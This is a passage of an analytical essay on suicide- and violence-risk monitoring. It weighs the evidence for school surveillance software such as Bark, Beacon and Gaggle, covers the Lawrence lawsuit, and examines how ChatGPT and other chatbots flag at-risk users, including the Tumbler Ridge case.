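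They found 227 students with at least one severe alert between July 2019 and May 2020. An alert was severe if Bark's reviewers confirmed that the student's writing indicated an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. The researchers matched each of these students with five others at the same school whom Bark had begun monitoring on the same day and who sent a similar number of emails. They compared how often Bark had previously detected eight kinds of content, such as cyberbullying, violence and signs of depression, between the two groups.

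Cyberbullying made up 1.97% of the online activity of students who later had a severe alert and 0.96% of other students' activity. Depression was the single category most strongly associated with a later severe alert. The odds of an alert were 1.82 times as high when the share of a student's activity that Bark classed as depression-related was about 2.7 times as high. The odds were 79 times as high for students with five or more of the eight kinds of content as for students with none, though the 95% range was wide, from 34 to 180.

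Even with an odds ratio of 79, most students with five or more of the eight kinds of content may not go on to have a severe alert. If 1 in 10,000 students with none of the eight kinds went on to have a severe alert, about 0.8% of students with five or more would.

The study also provides no evidence that monitoring prevents suicide. Bark monitored all 1,362 students, so there was no unmonitored group to compare them with, and the researchers didn't examine what schools did after an alert. The outcome they measured was another Bark alert. A student who writes openly about her life on a school account gives the software more to flag in every category, and one who attempts suicide without typing anything about it could have ended up in the comparison group. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on outcomes such as hospital stays and could not make causal claims.

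### The county study of GoGuardian Beacon

Since RAND's report, one study has looked at deaths. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025, compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 other counties. Suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021–22, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

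The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = (Beacon counties after − before) − (other counties after − before)

Subtracting the earlier rates removes any fixed difference between the groups. The result is still wrong if something besides Beacon changed differently in the two groups, as many things did in these years. For example, the economist Hansen and co-authors found that the return from online to in-person schooling was associated with a 12% to 18% increase in teenage suicides. If schools in the Beacon counties reopened later, suicide rates there would have stayed lower for a while even without Beacon. Districts that keep paying for a product for years may also have more money or more counsellors than those that never buy it or stop using it.

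The size of the difference attributed to Beacon is another reason for doubt. *Online harms?* (Rodway, Tham and colleagues, 2023) examined official investigations, mainly inquests, into 544 suicides by people aged 10 to 19 in the UK between 2014 and 2016. The investigations recorded suicide-related online experience in 24% of cases. In 13% the young person had searched for information about methods, and in 10% they had posted suicidal thoughts online. Even if monitoring had detected everyone in the 24% and schools had saved them all, deaths would have fallen by less than the difference attributed to Beacon.

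The true share is probably higher than 24%, because investigators won't have found everything and teenagers now do more online. But much of this activity happens on personal phones and accounts, and some young people in a Beacon county will attend schools without Beacon. Beacon may have prevented some deaths in these counties, but other causes probably explain most of the gap.

The preprint warns that causal inferences are limited. GoGuardian (2025) repeated this warning in a May 2025 post announcing the result. The post's footnote begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the study. By September, GoGuardian had dropped the warning and was listing the 26% figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

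### What vendors count as a life saved

Gaggle's survey reported one suicide prevented per 200 students over two years, which amounts to 250 per 100,000 students a year. The CDC recorded 11 suicides per 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 in 2021, and The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that youth rates have begun to fall. The survey therefore implies that monitoring prevents about 23 times as many suicides as normally occur. The ratio would be even higher for schoolchildren alone, because the CDC figure includes people in their early twenties, who have a higher suicide rate.

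If the claim were true, Gaggle would prevent 15,000 suicides a year among the roughly 6 million students it monitors. At the CDC's rate, about 660 suicides a year would be expected among that many students. In the same survey, 90% of Gaggle users reported that the software had helped prevent at least one suicide in the past two years. But only a little over half of average-sized districts, with 3,700 students, would have any suicides in that time.

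The figure is plausible if respondents counted every suicidal student their school had helped. Sumner and colleagues cite a national survey in which 18.8% of high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide in 2019. In a district with 3,700 students, 1,100 of them in high school, that rate would mean about 200 students a year, nearly all of whom would have survived anyway. The claim implies only 19 students in two years.

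Gaggle's count of 1,562 students saved in one school year has the same problem. It is more than twice the number of deaths expected among 6 million students. It is plausible as a count of students in crisis whom schools reached, but most people who attempt suicide do not die. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (Aseltine, James and colleagues, 2007) cites figures implying that roughly 700 to 1,400 American teenagers reported an attempt for each one who died. If Gaggle's 1,562 students had the average risk for teenagers who report an attempt, one or two of them would have died. Their risk was probably well above average, so the number of deaths prevented could be higher, but nobody can work it out from the count.

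GoGuardian claims that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to its footnote, the estimate is based on alerts that notified schools of 18,623 students at risk. The company appears to assume that every alert was correct and every response succeeded.

GoGuardian also cites Neosho, Missouri, which reported no suicides in the four years after it introduced Beacon alongside community programmes. According to the company, the district's youth suicide rate had been 30 times the national average. A district that buys software after a run of deaths will usually see fewer deaths afterwards, even if the software has no effect, because such runs are rare. At the national rate, a district of 5,000 students has about an 11% chance of going four years without a suicide.

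### How many students a trial would need

A trial could avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing which schools use monitoring. The difficulty is that suicide is rare enough for chance to hide a large effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of student-years needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* is the suicide rate without monitoring and *b* is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real). The table applies the formula to three possible effects. The last column assumes that a trial could randomly divide all 6 million of Gaggle's students into two groups.

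| Fall in suicides per 100,000 a year | Student-years needed in each group | Length of a trial with 3 million students in each group |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 8 | 3.5 million | 1.2 years |
| From 10 to 9 | 15 million | 5 years |
| From 10 to 9.6 | 96 million | 32 years |

A district with 10,000 students in each group would need about 350 years to detect the largest of these effects, so a single district's suicide figures provide almost no evidence about its software's effect.

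These totals are correct only if students' risks are independent. Students in the same district share schools, clinics and local troubles, so a trial would need more student-years, especially if the districts are large. If suicide rates typically vary by about 25% from one district to another, the increase is about 2% for districts of 3,700 students and about 56% for districts of 100,000.

The smallest effect may be the most realistic. Suppose that 24% of students who die by suicide leave some sign online, that half of those signs are on a school account, that the software and its reviewers find 72% of them, and that the school's response saves half of the students identified. Monitoring would then prevent about 4% of suicides, which is the fall from 10 to 9.6. All of these values except the 24% are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that give a 20% fall.

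An effect too small to detect could still be worth paying for. At this rate, 600 of every 6 million students would be expected to die by suicide each year, and preventing 4% of those deaths would save 24 lives. At $6 per student, the software would cost $36 million, or $1.5 million per life saved, less than American regulators commonly accept for safety measures. This calculation leaves out staff time and the harm to students the software wrongly flags, either of which could change the conclusion.

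### Studies that schools could run

Researchers can learn much more by studying outcomes that are more common than death, such as suicide attempts. If 5% of students attempt suicide in a year and monitoring cuts this to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 students in each group instead of millions. Clustering matters more here than it does for deaths. With 500 students per school and a modest similarity between students at the same school (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), the number rises sixfold to about 40,000 students, or 80 schools, in each group. Such a trial would be large but feasible. Aseltine and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study in which Signs of Suicide, a school prevention programme, reduced suicidal behaviour.

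Other useful outcomes include emergency visits for self-harm and the number of students who start treatment. Researchers have to measure these the same way in every school, using anonymous surveys or health records, and among all students rather than only those flagged. If they counted alerts instead, schools without monitoring would appear to have no students in danger. Students who start treatment may not get better, so researchers should also check whether suicidal thoughts become less frequent. They could use the same surveys to measure harms, by asking about police contact, outing and trust in school staff.

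A staggered rollout is probably the easiest design for schools to accept, because every district would eventually get the software. A state that plans to pay for monitoring in 120 districts could add 40 districts a year for three years, drawing lots for the order. Researchers would compare districts that have started with those still waiting in the same year, so a national event such as a pandemic would affect both groups. But the comparison ends once the last group starts, so this design would miss slow effects, such as students moving to their own phones.

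Even a national programme is hard to judge without a comparison group. Scientific American describes a study of 988, the American suicide crisis line, that compared deaths after its launch with the number expected. There were fewer deaths than expected, even when the researchers left out the pandemic years, but 988's contribution was still difficult to isolate.

Vendors could also test whether alerts help by comparing students whose messages score just above the alert threshold with those whose messages score just below it. The two groups may be very similar, but only the first triggers alerts. If later emergency visits were less common in that group, the alerts would probably be helping. The result would apply only to borderline cases, not to explicit suicide plans. Vendors would have to keep the scores of messages they didn't flag, and researchers would need permission to link those scores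 to health records.

A district also needs to know what else it could do with the money. Lawrence, Kansas, signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. Judging by Bryan and Lurye's comparison for Vancouver, that would pay for one counsellor for about a year and a half. At $6 per student, an average district of 3,700 students would pay about $22,000 a year, enough for a counsellor one day a week.

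It isn't obvious whether monitoring software or an extra day of counselling would protect more students. The extra day reaches few children, but the software creates work for counsellors, who are already scarce. Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said in The Independent that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without the right number of counsellors. A trial could give some districts the software and others counselling worth the same amount, counting both the price of the software and the value of the staff time spent on alerts. A third group could receive both, which would test whether alerts work better when more people can answer them.

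### Why outsiders cannot check

Researchers need data from vendors and districts for most of these studies. When Budington asked Lawrence in 2024 for evidence that Gaggle worked, the company declined to answer fully, citing intellectual property. Besides its survey, it offered only two cases: it had stopped a sexual predator's explicit videos from reaching an 11-year-old in Michigan, and it had identified a threat of a school shooting in New York State.

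A company could publish how many alerts were correct, or what happened to the students, without revealing how its software works. Drug companies already publish trial results while keeping manufacturing details secret. A monitoring company can have good reasons to keep its keywords and model secret, because competitors could copy them and students could learn which phrases to avoid.

The Bark study shows that some outside access is possible, since researchers from a public agency worked on anonymised records. But Bark approved the project through an internal process, and the analysis took place inside the company's systems. A vendor that chooses its researchers can also choose which questions they study. According to CSBA, RAND recommended that developers share data for evaluations of student outcomes and that schools track what happens after each alert. Districts could insist on both before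 signing a contract.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Students in Lawrence have had to go to court even to obtain basic records. In August 2025, nine current and former students of the district's two high schools sued the district in federal court. They allege that monitoring violated their First Amendment rights to freedom of speech and the press and their Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches and seizures. In their complaint, they describe a "sweeping, suspicionless monitoring program" that flagged and seized student artwork (Dunn, 2025, *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle, but a new tool has taken its place*). They also argue that Gaggle undermines its own purpose by intercepting students' appeals to teachers for help.

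Several of the students were journalists who worried about confidential reporting material. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from monitoring, but that the students allege the district never honoured the agreement.

In late October 2025, the district asked the court to dismiss many of the claims, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reported that the district did not tell the court it was now using ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of surveillance. The school board had not voted on the change. Student journalists requested contracts and internal communications about it, but the district did not respond, and in November the plaintiffs added this failure to their lawsuit.

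The district then admitted that it had shared no information publicly about the switch, but it denied breaking the law. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* describes its defence. The district argues that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment on platforms the school owns. On the First Amendment, it argues that the software only flagged files and temporarily quarantined them, and that some of the material might not be protected speech. It also contends that the Children's Internet Protection Act permitted and perhaps required the monitoring.

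The district points out that students were free to use Microsoft 365, which it also provided and which neither Gaggle nor ManagedMethods monitored. This may help to show that the district didn't restrict speech, but it is awkward for a safety programme, because a student who wanted to hide a suicide plan could do so on another school account. It is also hard to see how the Act could require monitoring on one platform but not the other.

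In the first major rulings in the case, in April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had violated the Kansas Open Records Act and ordered it to respond to the plaintiffs' record requests within days, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She also ruled that the change of vendor did not end the case, because the district had not "ceased or altered" the practice that the students were challenging. But she removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, and dismissed claims by students who had graduated and were no longer subject to monitoring. The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue.

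At a hearing later that month, Superintendent Jeanice Swift testified that the delay was due to concerns about student privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and uncertainty about how they would affect the lawsuit. Judge Vratil was not persuaded, and ruled in June that the district had not acted in good faith, calling its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. The judge also cited evidence that officials had focused on managing public perception of the monitoring.

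On 27 July, Vratil set the district's payment at $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The total is more than twice the $53,000 Lawrence paid to renew Gaggle for a year.

None of these rulings decides whether the monitoring was constitutional. As of 30 September 2026, the case was due for a jury trial in January 2027, according to Schneider. The monitoring's effectiveness could matter at trial, because the US Supreme Court has weighed how well a policy works against how far it intrudes when judging searches of students, as in a 2002 case on drug testing.

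## Flagging the users of AI chatbots

A student who keeps her worries off the school laptop may type them into a chatbot on her phone, and software may well flag them there too. AI companies now face most of the choices that schools face, with far more people to watch. Unlike school software, which reads what students wrote for somebody else, a chatbot is already part of the conversation, so it can also respond to a warning sign by answering the person who typed it.

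### From a conversation to an alert

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans what people write to ChatGPT using classifiers, language models, blocklists and tools that recognise copies of known files. When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a longer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

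The response depends on the kind of danger and on who the user is.

| Situation | Who decides | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| Any user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm | The chatbot | Shows local crisis lines and encourages the user to contact someone |
| A teenager with an account linked to a parent's shows signs of acute distress | Trained reviewers | May notify the parent, without opening the conversation to them |
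| An adult who has named a trusted contact seems at serious risk of self-harm | Trained reviewers | May notify the contact, without details from the chat |
| A user seems to be planning violence | Trained reviewers | Bans the user, and tells the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible |

This resembles the graded plan that suits schools. A chatbot can show a crisis line on weak evidence, because a user who was only writing a novel would be irritated only for a moment. It can also ask what the user meant, which might settle many of the doubtful cases that a school reviewer has to guess at.

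The trusted contact, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), is the newest of these responses. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in less than an hour. If the team agrees that the case looks serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to check in.

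Several parts of this design would have helped students whom school alerts harmed, although the feature is only for adults. The user picks the contact, so a gay teenager's hostile father wouldn't hear about a crisis just because the school had his number. The contact sees no transcript, and the user knows about the alert before it goes out. But the contact can't tell from the message whether to send a text or call an ambulance. The feature also doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate, and they may need it most.

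OpenAI has been more reluctant than schools to involve the police in suicide cases. In a 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities about young people who talk seriously about suicide when the company can't reach their parents, according to Fox News. Guidance for families from OpenAI (2025) also mentions giving emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager. The company's April 2026 description of when it notifies police covers only harm to others.

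### Guessing who is a child

Parental alerts work only if the company knows which users are children. Since January 2026 OpenAI has been rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how they use the account over time.

An adult whom the model misclassifies as a teenager gets a restricted version of ChatGPT until they prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says on a help page that Persona deletes the document within seven days and passes on only an age or date of birth. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version and annoyed at having to provide more personal details to leave it, but gives no figure for how common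 this is.

If one user in ten were under 18 and the model were right 90% of the time for both minors and adults, half the people it placed in the teenage version would be adults. The opposite mistake is less visible, because a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has no reason to complain, and the mistake won't lead to news stories about misfiring.

Even when a chatbot company correctly identifies a teenager, it can't alert a parent unless the family has linked accounts, whereas a school's alerts cover every student by default. Parents who link accounts are probably already more involved than average.

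Other companies have made different choices. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in a December 2025 post that a small classifier scans conversations as they happen, and a banner with helplines appears when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts. Claude's users must be 18 or over, and Anthropic closes accounts that it finds belong to minors. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Meta announced in January 2026 that it was pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls. Google announced in 2025 that it would estimate which American account holders were under 18, partly from what they search for and watch.

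A company that keeps children off its chatbot avoids many hard questions about when to alert a parent. But it also won't alert a parent or offer a crisis line when one of those children is in trouble, and the child may move to a chatbot that does neither.

### How accurate the flags are

OpenAI has explained the tradeoff in flagging users more frankly than most school vendors. It acknowledges in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. But it doesn't publish its own precision or recall there, or in its 2026 posts on trusted contacts and community safety.

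OpenAI reported that a new version of its GPT-5 model was 91% compliant with desired behaviour, up from 77%, in a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide that were chosen to be difficult. This score rates the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show how many suicidal users the system detected or how many of the people it flagged were fine. It is also an imperfect measure of the replies, since clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

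In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires companies to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not include the numbers, which are in separate data files. A single error rate for all moderation would be of little use here anyway, because a system that is excellent at recognising spam could still miss signs of despair.

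OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. If the true share of users were 0.06%, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 0.15% of users. OpenAI hasn't explained whether it corrected its estimate for such errors.

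A lawsuit gives rare details about the flags themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have not settled the matter. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has brought several similar cases together in one proceeding.

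If the figures are right, the system detected the danger repeatedly, and the main problem was that no rule required a person to decide what to do about an account with hundreds of flags. A threshold for each message can't add up those flags. A company also needs a threshold for the account, so that the tenth warning sign in a month counts for more than the first.

OpenAI took a step in that direction in May 2026, when it announced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user said earlier, so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in test cases about suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations, and by 52% in those about harming others. Both figures again measure replies. The notes averaged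 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a wrong note could make the chatbot treat an innocent question as a sign of danger. Schools have the same problem with old alerts. OpenAI limits the risk from its notes by keeping them only for a while and using them only when there is a serious concern.

### What it would take to review everyone

OpenAI's 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people in October 2025, when ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy (2025). On 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put weekly users at 1.2 billion, an increase of about half, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家. The table applies the same 0.15% to each figure. Reviewers at the school vendor Gaggle spent about 12 seconds on each item, and ten minutes is a guess at how long a careful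 reading takes.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning, at 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Weekly hours at 12 seconds each | 4,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Weekly hours at 10 minutes each | 200,000 | 225,000 | 300,000 |
| Full-time reviewers at 10 minutes each | 5,000 | about 5,600 | 7,500 |

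Only the first column uses a rate that OpenAI measured at the time. New users may differ from old ones, and the company may have changed how it counts. The table also assumes one review per person and no false alarms. GPT-4o mini, the small model that Bloom and colleagues tested on teenagers' typing, had a precision of 36%. At that precision, reviewers would read nearly three flags for every real case, and the 300,000 hours would rise to more than 800,000.

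It would be difficult but possible for people to review all of these cases. At 12 seconds each, the work would take 150 full-time people, fewer than the contractors Gaggle once used for about 5 million students. At ten minutes each and $15 an hour, the pay Gaggle was offering in 2024, wages would come to about $234 million a year, or 20 cents per weekly user. Trained clinicians at $50 an hour would cost $780 million, or 65 cents per user. By comparison, Gaggle charges schools around $6 per student. The larger obstacles are finding thousands of people who can do this work well in dozens of languages, and deciding whether strangers should read 1.8 million people's most private conversations every week.

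OpenAI has people read self-harm conversations mainly when there is a parent or trusted contact to notify, and crisis messages need no reviewer. If 1% of the 1.8 million people had such a contact, reviewers would get 18,000 cases a week, or about 107 an hour. At ten minutes each, 75 full-time staff could just about handle them. If 10% did, OpenAI would need 750 staff, too many to call a small team. These estimates are high, because not all of these cases would be serious enough for review. But as more people sign up for the feature, the workload will grow and the promise of a review within an hour will get harder to keep.

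Sending police to all 1.8 million would be a mistake, even if police could find them. At the suicide rate of 0.01% a year used earlier, about 2,300 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in a typical week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT beforehand, about 780 people would show explicit warning signs for each death that week. Many of the others would be in distress and would benefit from a crisis line or a friend, but very few would benefit from a police visit.

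### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI does involve the police in cases of violence. The hardest test so far of when it should do so came in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

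*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. According to one lawsuit, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company banned the account but didn't report it. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

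O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers in June had not identified credible and imminent planning. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed the attacker, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public.

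O'Leary wrote that several months earlier OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria, with help from mental health and police experts, to allow for users who never mention a target, a method and a time. She acknowledged that under the new criteria the company would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

The company changed its rules after banning the account and, judging by "several months", before the shooting. If staff had applied the new rules to accounts they had recently decided not to report, they might have called the police in time. O'Leary didn't mention any such check. Whenever a company or a school lowers its threshold, it should reread the cases that fell just short of the old one. This takes little work because there are far fewer of these cases than new flags, and someone has already judged them worrying.

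The ban may have failed to help, or even made things worse. It punished the user without helping her or warning anyone, and it left OpenAI unable to monitor an account its staff knew to be dangerous. She continued where nobody was monitoring her, much as students do when they switch to their own phones.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about what happened inside the company. The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026), and families of seven victims sued in April. On 2 September, 30 people who were at the school filed further complaints, alleging that OpenAI's own investigators had found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely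 false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

None of these claims has been tested at trial. The shooter's conversations could help settle whether the June decision was reasonable under the rules of the time, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province. She was announcing the province's own lawsuit against the company (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

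### Should the threshold be lower?

The rule used earlier for schools illustrates the case for reporting more. It says a response is worth making when the chance of danger is above *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *C* is the harm of a needless response and *B* is the benefit of a justified one. In that example, an unnecessary police visit did 20 points of harm. If stopping a mass shooting is worth 20,000 points, a visit is justified when the chance of an attack is above about one in a thousand. A standard of "credible and imminent" risk is surely much stricter.

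The same calculation also shows why people hesitate, since at that threshold police could visit up to 999 other people for each real attacker. It also assumes that a visit prevents the attack. If it does so only one time in ten, the benefit falls to 2,000 points and the threshold rises to about a 1% chance of danger.

Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said afterwards that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. The attacker had also left warning signs on the gaming platform Roblox. Another report might have changed nothing. It seems at least as likely that a report about planned gun violence would have meant more to officers who knew about the guns than it did to reviewers in San Francisco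 who didn't. This is a good argument for a lower threshold in doubtful cases, provided the police check what they already know before they send anyone.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues against lowering the standard for reporting users to the police. He accepts that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. A low standard could expose innocent users to police investigations, "or worse". It would also be hard to confine to chatbots, since the same reasoning applies to email, text messages and documents stored online. He would rather require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make.

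That proposal is modest and hard to object to, and OpenAI has partly met it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests it received from governments in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests, up from 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those 10. The page also lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But it doesn't include the number of times OpenAI itself decided to alert police about violence. Without that number, and some idea of how many reports turned out to be justified, the public can't tell whether the looser criteria have led to a few extra police visits or thousands.

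Transparency alone wouldn't satisfy Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024. He told Bond that nobody checks these safety systems except the companies that profit from them, and that companies should have to report violent threats. A legal duty would take the decision away from executives who might worry about bad publicity. But it would need to be written differently from Tennessee's law on school threats. Under a similar duty, a company with 1.2 billion users and a fear of lawsuits would probably report jokes on a much larger scale.

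### What the law requires

The first American laws on chatbots and suicide require much less than this. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis line. People harmed by a violation can sue.

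As enacted, neither law requires a company to tell a parent or the police about a suicidal user. They regulate the gentlest response, which is sensible because it does the least harm when the software is wrong.

From July 2027, California also requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, without any personal information. These counts will be useful for seeing trends, but, like a school's alert count, they could rise because more users are in distress, because the company has more users or because its classifier has become worse. The reports would be far more informative if they also included the classifier's precision and an estimate of missed cases, based on a small audited sample.

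Canada may go further. After Tumbler Ridge, federal ministers threatened to regulate AI companies unless OpenAI changed its practices, and British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when companies must contact the police. In September 2026, the province asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

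### What a chatbot company doesn't know

Chatbot companies can interpret text better than the school monitoring systems of a few years ago could. A current language model can distinguish a complaint about missing a bus from a suicide plan more often than a keyword list can, and a long conversation gives it more context than a single search. OpenAI's reviewers can also look at behaviour over time, whereas Gaggle's contractors said they had only seconds to review material.

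But judging a danger takes more than understanding the words. A school knows the student's name, her parents' phone number and often whether she already sees a therapist. OpenAI may have only an email address and a rough location. When the company first disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police, Al-Sibai asked how officers would find the right person. A mistake here is worse than in a school. If officers go to an old address, they frighten a stranger and the person in danger gets no help. Someone could also impersonate an enemy in a chat and type threats so that armed police go to the enemy's home.

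A school can also follow up, because a counsellor who talks to a student on Monday can look for her on Tuesday. When a ChatGPT user closes the window after seeing a crisis line, OpenAI generally doesn't learn whether they called it, so it gets little feedback on which of its reviewers' judgments were right. With users' permission, it could ask trusted contacts a single question a few days after an alert, such as whether the alert had been justified. The answers would give it a rough figure for precision, which most schools lack.

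Most chatbot users are adults. A school has a duty of care towards children and a recognised right to contact their parents, but an adult who talks about suicide has a much stronger claim than a child to decide who hears about it, and may have chosen a chatbot precisely because it isn't a person. This is a good reason to make self-harm alerts opt-in for adults, as OpenAI does, even though an opt-in system will miss many people. An adult's claim to decide who is told is weaker when the danger is to somebody else.

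### Whether people hold back

OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about the police made many users angry, and one comment that Al-Sibai quotes invoked Stalin, but this anger doesn't show that people changed what they typed. The school research doesn't settle the question either, because a student fears being called to the office by someone she knows, while a ChatGPT user is dealing with a distant company that will almost certainly never contact anybody about them.

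Holding back would matter more with chatbots than it does at school, though. When a student stops writing about suicide on a school account, the school loses a warning sign. A chatbot company would lose the same sign if an adult stopped mentioning suicide to the chatbot, and the adult would also lose the reply, with its crisis line and its suggestion to call a friend. Some adults will turn to a model running on their own computer, where no company scans what they write and perhaps nothing prompts them to get help.

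OpenAI is very well placed to measure this. It could compare the share of conversations about suicide, violence and a neutral subject in the weeks before and after it announced police reporting, as Penney did with Wikipedia articles after the Snowden leaks. If only talk of violence fell, the reason would be unclear, because either dangerous people or novelists might have left. A drop in talk of suicide would be more worrying, because OpenAI had said it wouldn't report those users. The promise of confidentiality with clear exceptions worked fairly well in the trial with Californian teenagers, so it would also be worth testing whether a plain sentence about who gets reported, shown at the right moment, brings some people back.

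### Learning from conversations without naming anyone

A company can learn what troubles its users without identifying them. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system for studying conversations in bulk. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. The model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system discards groups with too few users, so analysts see only patterns that many people share. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right topics 94% of the time.

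Anthropic used Clio in 2025 to study about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and found that 2.9% were about emotional support, advice or companionship. Studies like this can show that people are asking a chatbot about a new method of self-harm, or that it responds badly to grief in one language. They can also help find missed cases, which is hard for schools to do. If a group of conversations is plainly about suicide but the classifier has flagged few of them, it is probably missing some slang or indirect phrasing. Anthropic has used Clio to look for such mismatches. Staff can then correct the classifier after reading a description of the group instead of thousands of private chats.

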